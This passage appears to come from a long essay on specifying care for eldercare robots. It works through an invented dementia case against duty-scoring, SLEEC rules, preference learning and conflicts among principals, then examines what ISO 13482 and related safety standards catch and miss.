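Some parts of care can be fully specified beforehand, while others, as Mol argues, have to be worked out as the care is given. A doctor can specify a dose, and a care home can specify what staff do after a fall. Even skilled persuasion may contain a rule. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports interviews with people in a nursing home about a robot that would take residents to therapy. "We always try to motivate the residents at least twice,"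 one therapist said. An engineer could easily program two attempts, but the therapist also had to judge whether a resident was wavering or had made up her mind, and doubted that a robot could recognise the difference.

Edwards (2009) argues that the plausible versions of care ethics add little to the "four principles" nurses already learn: respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be fair. If so, a robot that could weigh those principles well might not need a separate theory of care, though it would still need to recognise when somebody was wavering.

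Tronto herself saw a need for explicit standards. In *Creating Caring Institutions* she recalls a teacher who could tell just from being in a school whether its head was caring. Tronto wanted to give people who can't do this a more systematic way to judge. Written standards can therefore be useful even if no machine could follow them.

### A refusal at nine and a walk at two

An invented case shows what different specifications would do. Mrs Abe is 86 and has dementia. At 9 p.m. she refuses her blood-pressure tablet. At 2 a.m. she gets out of bed and wants to walk to the toilet alone, although she is unsteady and her physiotherapist has asked her to walk with someone.

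The tablet has recently been making Mrs Abe dizzy when she stands up, so her refusal may be sensible and may even make the walk safer. One carer on the day shift has noticed the dizziness, but Mrs Abe can't explain it.

A good carer would ask what was wrong with the tablet and perhaps try again later. The University of Connecticut (UConn, 2020) gives pharmacists similar advice in a training text. Patients have the final say, but a first refusal needn't end the matter, and staff have to understand the reason. A vegan may refuse a medicine that contains animal products and accept one that doesn't. Mrs Abe may also need a different tablet, in which case encouraging her to take this one won't solve the problem.

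### An activity and a level of independence

Japan's development guidance links a care robot to an activity and to how independently the user can do it. It draws on the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Organization adopted in 2001. The ICF gives each activity a code, such as d450 for walking, and grades difficulty from 0 (none) to 4 (complete).

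Two grades can follow the code. The first describes performance, meaning what the person does in her usual surroundings with the help she has there. The second describes capacity, meaning what she can do without help. If Mrs Abe has mild difficulty walking with a frame and a carer but severe difficulty without them, her code is d450.13.

This gives a developer a much better starting point than a load in kilograms. A robot that keeps her first grade at 1 when no carer is present has replaced some of the carer's help. A training device that improves her second grade from 3 to 2 has made her better at walking. The machine that lifts her full weight does neither, so the developer would need another justification for it.

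For Mrs Abe, the method might produce a design for a walking aid that steadies her on the way to the toilet, and perhaps a medicine reminder. It needs an assessment of what she can do, ideally at night as well as in the physiotherapist's gym. The robot can't use the method to decide what to do at two o'clock, because the objective is in the design documents and not in the robot's software.

The classification also has no good way to record what Mrs Abe wants. The WHO included "personal factors", such as habits and past experience, in its model of functioning but didn't give them codes. An assessor could record a refused tablet as difficulty looking after her health, even if the refusal protected her from a fall. This matters more when an insurer pays a care home according to measured function.

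### Duties with scores

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, put the objective into the robot itself. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons had software learn one from cases in which ethicists agree.

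*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a robot that represents each action as a row of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Anderson and Anderson built a prototype on NAO, a small humanoid robot, to remind people to take their medicine. An overseer entered when the medicine was due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. The scores changed as time passed.

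In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) worked through the scores for a patient who refuses a tablet that would only make her more comfortable. The table also includes an invented case in which missing a heart tablet would cause harm.

| Tablet and robot's action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort tablet, tell a supervisor | 0 | +1 | −2 |
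| Comfort tablet, accept the refusal | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Heart tablet, tell a supervisor | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Heart tablet, accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons assume that the robot should accept the refusal of the comfort tablet. Suppose ethicists also agree that it should tell a supervisor about the refusal of the heart tablet. The software subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives (0, −2, +4) for the comfort tablet and (+2, +2, −4) for the heart tablet. It also reverses every sign to create examples of choices the robot should not make.

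Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, explain the learning step. The software starts with a rule so loose that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule excludes all the bad choices. If this also excludes a good choice, the software adds an alternative set of minimums. One rule that fits both tablets is to prefer action A to action B if

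Δharm ≥ 1, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −3)

Here Δharm is how much better A is than B at avoiding harm, and Δautonomy is how much better it is at respecting autonomy. In this small example, the robot puts preventing harm first and otherwise respects the refusal. The Andersons say they have proved that a simpler system, which would multiply each duty by a weight and add up the results, can't capture how the duties interact.

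The Andersons imagine an eldercare robot, EthEl, that accepts the delay when a resident who is busy talking puts off his medicine. Later, when he will soon be in pain without it, EthEl reminds him again, explains the problem and finally fetches a nurse. Mrs Abe would probably get similar treatment at nine o'clock. At two, if somebody had scored actions such as watching, offering help and calling a carer, the robot would rank them.

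The ranking depends on those scores. If an overseer entered the harm of missing the tablet but not the harm of taking it, the robot would press Mrs Abe to take something that makes her dizzy. The system also needs an assessment of how autonomous her refusal is. Hooker and Kim quote the principle that the Andersons' system learned from its medical cases, which is to challenge a decision only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or lose a major benefit. When someone has dementia, carers and families often disagree about whether a decision is autonomous.

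The Andersons tested their learned principles with 28 questions, including some about driving and rescue work. Five ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. But 60 per cent of the questions came from cases used in training, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, which is close to the choice that Mrs Abe's carer faces at nine.

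The Andersons respond that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to, because doing nothing is also a choice. They also distrust ethicists' intuitions, citing evidence that these aren't much better than other people's.

In Hooker and Kim's alternative, a robot violates someone's autonomy only when it interferes with a plan for which she has coherent reasons. Telling a supervisor that a patient refused a tablet doesn't stop her from doing anything, so it doesn't violate her autonomy. If she lost privileges as a result, reporting the refusal could still be acceptable, provided she had given informed consent to the policy and had realistic alternatives.

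This handles the tablet more convincingly than a score of −2 does, but it's risky when applied to the walk. Hooker and Kim say that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale doesn't violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. A busy carer could easily conclude that a confused woman in a corridor has no rationale when she is looking for the toilet. Consent from the day she moved in doesn't help much if she can't remember giving it.

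### Rules with "unless" clauses

SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to express, set out responses to events without using scores. Each rule has a default response, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". A rule for Mrs Abe might be: "When she gets up at night, call a carer, unless she declines help, in which case do not call, unless she is unsteady, in which case call."

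A lawyer or a nurse can read a written rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a row of numbers. Software can also check it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. One rule required ALMI to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another required it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person did not agree, in which case it was not allowed to call for four minutes.

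The two rules can conflict, though each looks reasonable. If the smoke alarm sounds one minute after a fall, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute and the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. A program that compares pairs of rules found this conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which makes it possible to obey both rules.

With this repair, though, neither rule stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes once a minute has passed, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have protected the person's refusal for longer. The software can find a contradiction, but people still have to decide how best to remove it.

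A second program checks the rules as a whole against lists of dangers to avoid and things the robot must be able to do. This check showed that ALMI could never call for help for an unconscious person, because the rule required the person's agreement. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree, so the robot has to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person has answered.

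Mrs Abe's rule has a subtler fault. She is always unsteady, so the last exception always applies and her refusal never has any effect. The program could detect this only if somebody had listed "she can sometimes walk without staff" as something the rules must allow.

The order of the exceptions matters too. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient does fewer repetitions than planned, the robot encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she is. It checks for a physical problem and alerts a nurse only after those two steps. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and left severe problems to another part of the software. But if a patient does fewer repetitions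 because her knee hurts, the robot will encourage her before it responds to the pain.

In 750 simulated situations, the software always chose the action that the rules required, usually in less than a tenth of a second. These tests did not assess whether the rules were good. They also gave the software the facts directly, so the robot didn't have to work out whether anyone was in pain. Four academics reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, but all four had published research on SLEEC methods.

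In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated such rules into a form that standard reasoning programs can use, but they say that the whole system still needs an ethical review. Another difficulty is that conditions such as "unsteady" or "distressed" are matters of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The statement "Mrs Abe is unsteady" could then be 0.6 true, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot should do at that value.

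### What language models can add

In recent SLEEC research, language models have mainly helped people to write and repair the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to help people understand and resolve conflicts found by checking software, including one among ALMI's rules. A nurse who can't read the checker's output could then help repair the rules.

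A language model could also work at the bedside. It could read Mrs Abe's care notes, connect the dizziness with the tablet, and ask her about it in ordinary words. None of the other methods would make that connection unless somebody had anticipated it. The model could also judge whether "not now, dear" was a refusal or a request to come back later.

But the formal checks wouldn't cover those judgements, because they only show what the robot will do if its information is right. If the model had to interpret 20 of residents' answers a night and got 95 per cent right, it would make about one mistake a night, and the robot would then follow the wrong clause. A home could reduce the danger by letting the model suggest to a nurse why a resident had refused, but not letting it decide that a resident had agreed.

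### Learning from what she does

A robot could instead try to infer Mrs Abe's preferences from her behaviour. Engineers often assume that people are more likely to choose an option the more they prefer it. In a common version of this model, the chance that she refuses the tablet is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−βu))

Here u is how strongly she prefers refusing the tablet to taking it, and β is how reliably she acts on her preferences. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If she refuses on eight evenings out of ten, the formula gives βu = ln 4, or about 1.39.

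The robot can't tell the two quantities apart from these choices alone. If β is 1, her preference u is 1.39. If β is 0.1, because dementia often leads her to do something other than what she wants, the same refusals imply a preference ten times as strong. The engineer has to choose a value for β or find other evidence, and the choice affects how much weight the robot gives her refusal relative to other concerns, such as the risk to her health.

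Illness also changes preferences. Suppose Mrs Abe took the tablet on 81 of the 90 evenings before her dizziness began, but on only two of the ten evenings since. A robot that pools all 100 evenings will estimate an 83 per cent chance that she accepts it, although her recent rate is 20 per cent. Using only recent evenings would fix this, but the robot would then also learn from a week when an infection left her unusually confused.

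Her preferences are even harder to infer from what she does at night. If staff have always caught up with her at the door, every recorded walk to the toilet is with a carer. A robot could infer that she likes company, when she has never had the chance to go alone.

Preference learning therefore predicts what Mrs Abe will choose, and it needs many examples of choices she was free to make. It may work better for deciding how to help than whether to help. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that helps people with dementia take their medicines and adapts its help to each person. The robot's designers tested it with healthy adults and consulted people involved in dementia care. Such a robot might learn that Mrs Abe needs to see the pillbox as well as hear a reminder, which is useful if she wants to take the pill.

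### Whose wishes count?

Mrs Abe, her daughter, the night worker, the home and the insurer are all principals, meaning people or organisations whose instructions or interests the robot might have to serve. Suppose that at two o'clock Mrs Abe can walk to the toilet alone, walk there with the night worker, or use a portable toilet beside the bed.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
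| Mrs Abe | Walk alone | Walk with worker | Bedside toilet |
| Her daughter | Walk with worker | Bedside toilet | Walk alone |
| Night worker | Bedside toilet | Walk alone | Walk with worker |

All three rankings are understandable. The daughter fears a fall, while the worker has other residents to look after and can't spare ten minutes. But two of the three people prefer walking alone to walking with the worker, two prefer walking with the worker to the bedside toilet, and two prefer the bedside toilet to walking alone. Whichever option the robot picks, a majority would prefer another one.

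Counting the home and the insurer might break the deadlock, but the result would depend on whom the designer chose to count. Giving each person a weight has the same problem. It also treats Mrs Abe's walk as a matter for a vote, when she has a much stronger claim than the others to decide whether she walks.

The people in Zhong and Schmiedel's study didn't give everyone equal weight. All the groups agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Caregivers were stricter about residents walking back to their rooms alone, because some residents couldn't judge the danger. "In this case, safety comes first," one said. Under these views, Mrs Abe could refuse the tablet but not walk alone. The study included only five residents, one of whom wanted to go back alone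 to avoid burdening the robot.

Another way to handle several principals is to give each a limited role. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If her doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, which could signal depression or interfere with her medicines, the robot should contact the doctor and refuse the wine. This rule is clear, but it gives the doctor a good deal of power over how the patient spends her evening, and the patient may not know about the instruction.

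A home could also set the balance for everyone. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated an eldercare robot whose "character" could be adjusted to suit the place where it worked. One home might have its robot report every refused tablet, while another might want only repeated refusals reported. A resident who disagreed with the home's setting would need some way to change it.

Mrs Abe may even disagree with her younger self. Suppose that before her illness she wrote that she always wanted to take her medicines and never risk a fall. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that wishes a person expresses while competent should guide her later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people can't foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that their present interests may matter more. An engineer who chooses how many years of behaviour a robot learns from is taking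 a position in this dispute, perhaps without realising it.

### A narrow machine and a competent worker

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe offers a method for designing care robots instead of a formula for them to follow. As Zhong and Schmiedel describe it, designers examine the setting, the care task, the people involved and the type of robot. They then ask how four values appear in the task: the carer's attentiveness, responsibility and competence, and the reciprocity of the person receiving care.

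When a nurse hands Mrs Abe a tablet, the nurse can also see whether Mrs Abe's hand shakes and hear her complain of dizziness. An automatic dispenser would remove that opportunity. A designer who followed van Wynsberghe's method might have a robot bring the medicines to the door and leave the nurse to hand them over. This would save less labour than a dispenser, but the nurse would be more likely to find out why Mrs Abe doesn't want the tablet.

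It also suggests that the robot may not need a theory of care. EthEl fetches a nurse when a refusal becomes serious, and the exercise robot alerts one when a patient has a physical problem. If a person has to deal with the difficult cases anyway, a home could buy a reminder for nine o'clock and a bed sensor for two o'clock. These devices have specifications narrow enough for an engineer to test and staff to understand, and the carer can do the adjusting that Mol describes.

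This is probably the best arrangement available to most homes, but it works only if the worker is free to come, knows the resident and has the authority to ignore the machine. At night the worker may be alone with many residents, or a part-timer who has never met Mrs Abe. A simple handset could help by showing a note from the day shift, such as "Dizzy after blood-pressure tablet, ask doctor", provided the carer who noticed the dizziness had time to type it in.

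## What did safety standards catch, and what did they miss?

An engineer can test a narrow device such as a lift or a medicine reminder, but somebody first has to decide what counts as dangerous. For care robots, the main reference is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It was the first safety standard for robots outside industry published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Makers don't have to follow it, but a court could use it as a benchmark after a serious accident, according to *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI.

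Factories traditionally keep people safe by fencing robots off and cutting the power when something goes wrong. Neither works well in a care home, because a carer can't help someone through a fence, and a walking aid that suddenly locks its wheels may throw its user forward. The Japan Embedded Systems Technology Association (2016) therefore argued that care robots also need "safety that doesn't stop". Under ISO 13482, a robot may slow down or steer around a person instead of halting.

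### Which machines the standard covers

ISO 13482 has detailed requirements for three types of robot. A mobile servant robot travels to bring people objects or information. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's strength or supports their movements. It is either strapped on, like Cyberdyne's HAL suit, or held, like a powered walking aid. A person carrier robot takes people from place to place. Makers of other personal care robots can also apply the standard, but it excludes toys, industrial robots and medical devices.

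Whether a robot counts as medical depends on its intended use. ISO's guidance on applying the standard (2019) classes an exoskeleton as a physical assistant robot if a worker wears it to move a patient, and as a medical robot if it compensates for the wearer's disability. It also classes a robot that transfers a patient between bed and wheelchair as medical. Yet BSI's guide lists helping people get out of bed as something personal care robots can do. If a robot fits more than one category, the manufacturer chooses one and states the intended use.

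ISO 13482 doesn't cover monitoring devices, the most common care robots in Japanese care homes. ISO defines both a robot and a simpler "robotic device" as mechanisms with powered movement, and a sensor under a mattress has no powered movement. Other standards cover the sensor's electrical safety, but its maker has no reason to use ISO 13482 to check whether a carer will hear the alert.

### From a trapped hand to a certificate

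In 2014, Panasonic's Resyone, the bed with a section that becomes a wheelchair, was among the first products certified under ISO 13482. The Japan Quality Assurance Organization issued the certificate, because ISO writes standards but doesn't certify products. Cyberdyne also obtained an ISO 13482 certificate for the lumbar version of HAL.

The example below illustrates the method using Resyone's basic design, but the hazards and numbers are invented and don't come from Panasonic's risk assessment.

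The maker begins by listing hazards. The standard supplies typical ones, but the maker must also consider the particular design, users with different physical conditions and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. Suppose the list for the bed includes a resident's hand hanging over the edge as the wheelchair section rejoins the bed, and the chair tipping when she leans out to reach a slipper.

For each hazard, the maker then estimates the risk, which ISO defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A trapped hand might be fairly likely and cause a broken finger. If that risk is unacceptable, the maker reduces it in a fixed order, which Inoue (2019), in *生活支援ロボットの安全性評価に関する検討*, describes as a three-step method:

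1. Change the design so that the hazard disappears or does less harm, for example by reshaping the edges so that no gap can close on a hand.
2. Add protection, such as a sensor that stops the movement when something is in the way.
3. Warn users about the remaining risk on labels and in the manual.

The order matters because a warning works only if a carer has read it, remembers it and has time to follow it. A gap that can't trap a hand is safe even if the carer has never seen the manual.

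For tipping, an engineer can calculate what the design has to withstand. A chair on a sideways slope tips when

tan θ = b/h

Here θ is the angle of the slope, h is the height of the combined centre of gravity of chair and resident, and b is the horizontal distance from that centre to the downhill wheels, measured on level ground. If h is 60 cm and b is 25 cm, the chair tips at about 23 degrees. If leaning out moves the centre of gravity 10 cm towards those wheels, b falls to 15 cm and the chair tips at 14 degrees. A test with a dummy sitting upright would miss this, so the maker has to foresee that a resident might lean out to reach for a slipper.

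ISO has published test methods for personal care robots, but the manufacturer decides which to use based on its own risk assessment, and BSI notes that the assessment can justify other tests. This makes sense for a field that includes products as different as robotic suits and robotic beds. But if the manufacturer overlooks a hazard in its assessment, that hazard may never be tested.

Japan opened a robot safety centre in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, in 2010 to do the testing. The centre was part of a project by the state agency NEDO to bring personal care robots into practical use, which an outside committee assessed in NEDO's *「生活支援ロボット実用化プロジェクト」事後評価報告書* (2014). The Japan Automobile Research Institute, which has long experience of crash tests with dummies, runs the centre. Engineers there can test a robot's stability, braking, strength and resistance to electrical interference, as well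 as what happens when it hits someone.

The maker must then verify and validate the robot. Verification means producing evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements, for example that a robotic chair stays upright on a slope of 10 degrees. Validation means producing evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use, such as moving a frail person around a care home. Validation is broader, but it covers only the intended use that the maker has already written down. If that use is "transfer from bed to wheelchair", the evidence needn't show that the resident wanted to get up.

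Even with this method, new companies struggled to work out what was safe enough. *ロボット介護機器の安全基準ガイドライン策定に関する研究開発*, a project that Isamu Kajitani led at the research institute AIST from 2021 to 2025, therefore set measurable safety levels and developed tests for worn transfer aids, free-standing transfer aids and outdoor mobility aids. The team planned to publish its guidelines in March 2025 and then submit drafts for national standards. With a shared test for all transfer aids, each maker would have less to work out alone.

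### The failures in care homes, clause by clause

The table compares ISO 13482 with problems carers and researchers have reported in care technology. Crushing and tipping also represent the ordinary mechanical dangers of beds and lifts. The last column shows whether a certified product could still have the problem.

| Problem | Does the 2014 standard address it? | Who would have to notice? | Possible in a certified device? |
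|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing or pressing too hard | Yes, under moving parts, contact and force | Test engineer, then the carer | Yes, but less likely |
| Tipping | Yes, under motion and stability | Test engineer, then the carer | Yes, especially outside the stated limits |
| Slow set-up | Only if it creates a hazard | Carer | Yes |
| Hidden work for staff | No | Carer and manager | Yes |
| Missed alert from a bed sensor | No, a sensor alone isn't a robot | Night worker | The standard doesn't apply |
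| More falls among residents who now walk more | Partly, if the aid itself is unstable | Physiotherapist or whoever reviews falls | Yes |
| Distress or attachment | Partly, under stress | Resident, carer or relative | Yes |
| Maker withdraws support | No, the durability clause concerns the machine | Manager | Yes |

The standard deals best with harm that happens quickly, to one person, through contact with the machine. An engineer can reproduce a trapped finger in a laboratory and measure the force. The standard deals poorly with problems that appear over weeks, or that depend on how staff and residents change their behavior once the machine is there.

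Slow set-up isn't dangerous in itself, but it can lead to unsafe use. If a strap takes a minute to fasten and three residents are calling, a carer may leave it off. Makers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the risk assessment should cover a strap that busy carers will predictably skip, and the maker should look for a design that doesn't need it. The maker has to watch a busy shift to learn which steps carers skip.

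A walking aid could pass every stability test and still lead to more falls because its user walks more. This hazard is harder for engineers to list, and certification shows only that the aid itself met the requirements.

For missed alerts, some safety engineers use a broader method called STPA. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the method. It considers commands that are missing, mistimed, out of order or continued for too long, and traces each to a cause. Applied to a whole night shift, it could include the carer who switches off a sensor to wash a resident and forgets to turn it back on. The method still depends on how well the analyst understands the shift.

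### Rules for the home that uses the robot

A safe machine can become dangerous when people use it in ways the maker ruled out. Nakabo (2019), in *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots*, therefore argues that safety depends on how people operate and manage a robot as well as on the machine itself. In July 2019, Japan adopted JIS Y 1001, a national standard for organisations that provide services with robots.

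The Japan Robot Association then took the idea to ISO, where it became the basis of ISO 31101. The association wanted rules for sellers and operators as well as manufacturers, because using a robot outside its limits can make the risk unacceptable. A care home that followed such rules would decide who may use a lift, how staff learn to use it, who checks it and what happens after a near miss.

This would address several of the failures in the table better than another test in Tsukuba. It would also give more work to understaffed homes. A manager who has no time to have the bed sensors checked is unlikely to set up a full safety management system voluntarily.

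A private home may have no manager. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what people in several communities thought about wellbeing robots, cites Winfield and Studley's finding that there is a regulatory gap for robots in private homes. Its participants wanted makers to test robots on many different kinds of people. According to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, a July 2025 report on home care robots called for tailored rules in the United Kingdom.

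### Stress and attachment

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 has a clause on hazards due to "stress, posture and usage", and the 2024 draft of its replacement has a separate heading for mental stress. *Who Owns The Robot?* therefore goes slightly too far when it says that the standard doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. However, the whole 2014 clause takes up about a page, compared with about eight for hazards due to the robot's motion. Length is only a rough guide to importance, but the difference suggests that the committee had more to specify about motion.

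Mental stress can lead to physical harm too. Staff told Zhong and Schmiedel that a fright could endanger a vulnerable resident, for instance when a robot comes to find her and take her to therapy. An engineer could reduce this risk by making the robot approach slowly from the front and announce itself. Caregivers, therapists and relatives also wanted the robot to give residents a sense of security, which is much harder to test.

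Attachment is hard to list as a hazard because it begins with the robot working as intended. A maker assessing Paro would have had to foresee an attachment like Ito's at Sakura and then decide whether it was harmful, which even her carers couldn't agree on.

BS 8611, a British guide from 2016, addresses such questions directly. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. ISO 13482 covers safety hazards but not ethical ones. A maker could use both, though a guide can only help it think about a hazard such as deception, not set a measurable limit for it as one might for force.

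Commercial hazards matter for companion robots because the company may keep control after the sale. In an opinion article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that the problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it". If the company shuts down the servers that a talking doll depends on, the user may lose a daily companion even if its motors and batteries are safe.

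### Wrong decisions by the robot

The standard has a clause on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" and requires makers to consider the uncertainty of a robot's decisions and what happens if it decides wrongly. BSI explains that the requirements aim to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit the harm if one occurs. It gives the example of a person carrier that checks that the passenger is seated properly before it sets off.

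The same approach could help with the humanoid that Charm Care hopes will answer nurse calls. Suppose a resident who can't swallow thin liquids safely asks for water. The company could reduce the chance of a mistake by giving the robot her swallowing instructions and testing whether it follows them. It could also limit the harm by having the robot take drinks only to staff. Taking drinks only to staff works even if the robot misunderstands her, but it saves less labour.

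In its 2019 guidance, ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for a personal care robot's autonomous actions, because these robots still had fairly little autonomy. A user who follows the instructions is not responsible for harm caused by the robot's decisions. This rule is good for care workers, who can't inspect the software, and it gives manufacturers a reason to limit the robot's autonomy.

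According to the guidance, the clause was expected to grow as robots became more autonomous. Judging by its table of contents, the 2024 draft still has only about a page on it, although the draft now lists ways to verify and validate this part of the design. That might be enough for a robot that chooses between two routes down a corridor, but a robot with a language model can make many more kinds of mistake, too many to list in advance.

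A wrong decision may also look correct. If a maker specifies that a robot should get residents to breakfast by eight, the robot may choose a safe route, move slowly and seat everyone properly, but wake a resident who needed to sleep. The mistake is in the specification, so an assessor who treats a decision as wrong only when it departs from the specification or causes an injury will miss it.

### Why the accident record says so little

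Equipment much simpler than robots has hurt and killed people. The US Food and Drug Administration has warned that falls from patient lifts have caused head injuries, broken bones and deaths. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has repeatedly warned that people have become trapped in the rails of care beds and that some have died. These warnings exist partly because lifts and care beds are very widely used.

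Care robots have no comparable public record of injuries by machine type and hours of use. The Japanese near-miss collection described earlier generally leaves out accidents that a product itself caused. MHLW's standard accident form for care homes covers causes related to the resident, the staff and the surroundings, but has no separate heading for equipment. A home can still mention a robot in its description of an accident, but anyone counting these accidents later has to read the descriptions one by one.

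Few reported injuries could mean that the robots are well designed, that homes seldom use them, or that staff seldom report injuries. Suppose, for example, that 200 lifting robots each make six transfers a day for a year, or 438,000 transfers in total, and nobody reports an injury.

The true rate could still be above zero. If injuries happen at random and an average year would bring three reports, there is about a 5 per cent chance of getting none in a given year. Three reports a year is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the average. The table shows what that limit implies for a home that makes 400 transfers a day, as Sakura did.

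| Assumption | Injury rate could be as high as | In a home with 400 transfers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Homes report every injury | 1 in 146,000 transfers | One a year |
| Homes report one injury in ten | 1 in 14,600 | One every five weeks |
| Homes report one in ten and use each robot once a day | 1 in 2,400 | One every six days |

The same empty record could come from a very safe machine or from one that no home should use. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how many transfers each robot made. Many machines could count their own transfers, so makers could easily supply the number.

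*Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a data recorder for social robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can learn what happened just before an accident without having to rely on the memories of people who may be confused, frightened or worried about blame. In a bedroom, the recorder would raise the same privacy questions as a camera unless it stored only the robot's own movements and commands.

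### A revision that leaves out carrying people

In the 2014 edition, ISO noted that there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions, and suggested that later editions might give more complete figures for groups such as older people. This gap is serious for a care robot because a push that a healthy volunteer barely feels can tear an 88-year-old's skin.

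BSI's *Robotics*, a notice about the proposed revision, says the standard needs replacing partly because the first edition did not adequately cover the hazards of particular types of service robot, since few were in real use in 2014. Some requirements also took too little account of which parts robot makers could buy. The revision would draw on several manufacturers' experience of getting their robots certified, which is useful but does not cover what happens once a carer has used the robot for six months.

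The result, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), went to a vote as a draft between August and November 2024. It covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in both personal and professional use, and adds requirements for cyber-security, data privacy and robots that use lifts between floors. A long section on wearable robots includes clauses on putting the device on, taking it off and injuries from bending a joint too far.

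The draft drops the clauses on person carriers, and its scope excludes any requirements for "transportation of persons with service robots". On a plain reading, the exclusion applies to a humanoid that carries someone from a bed to a wheelchair, as AIREC did with a mannequin, though the committee may mainly have had small vehicles in mind. Medical standards apply instead if the maker calls such a robot a medical device, but if the maker calls it a household helper, the new standard may have no specific requirements for the most dangerous part of its job. The final text could still close this gap.

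ISO registered a final draft of the new ISO 13482 for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's listing still showed the draft awaiting approval and the 2014 edition, last confirmed in 2020, in force. The testing company Intertek has since advertised a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that it expects the new edition this year or has already seen it published. *Physical AI*, from October 2026, still cites the 2014 edition. These two sources don't establish whether the new edition has been published.

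Meanwhile, Japan issued a more specific national safety standard in January 2025. JIS B 8446-4 covers mobile service robots with arms, which are closer to the humanoids now being tested than any of the three original types.

### The dispute over relationships

The best-known criticism of the revision comes from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety isn't a fixed property of a machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot perceives and does next.

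A walking aid shows what he means. If it steadies a woman well, she may lean on it more, walk further and stop holding the handrail. The aid then carries more of her weight than in her first week. A test on the first day would not measure how she and the aid move together a month later.

Lee accepts that the standard acknowledges unpredictability and wrong decisions, but objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction itself. He thinks makers can't avoid the problem by limiting where a home robot works, because visitors, clutter and changeable behaviour are normal in a home. He also asks "Whose gait sets the baseline?" and says that the groups writing the standard don't systematically include older adults.

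Some of this criticism seems too strong. ISO 13482 already requires makers to consider users' differing conditions and people's unexpected movements, and the 2024 draft lists verification methods for autonomous decisions. BSI says consumer representatives helped develop the 2014 edition. Narrow limits are also more practical in a nursing home than in a family house, because a nursing home can keep a robot out of bedrooms at night or allow only trained staff to operate it.

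But Lee is right about the baseline. A committee that sets a safe walking speed has to base it on how some group of people walks, and a maker that tests with its own healthy employees has chosen them as that group without discussing it. ISO could require makers to state the age, strength and cognitive condition of the people they tested with. A care home could then check whether anyone with dementia had tested the walking aid.

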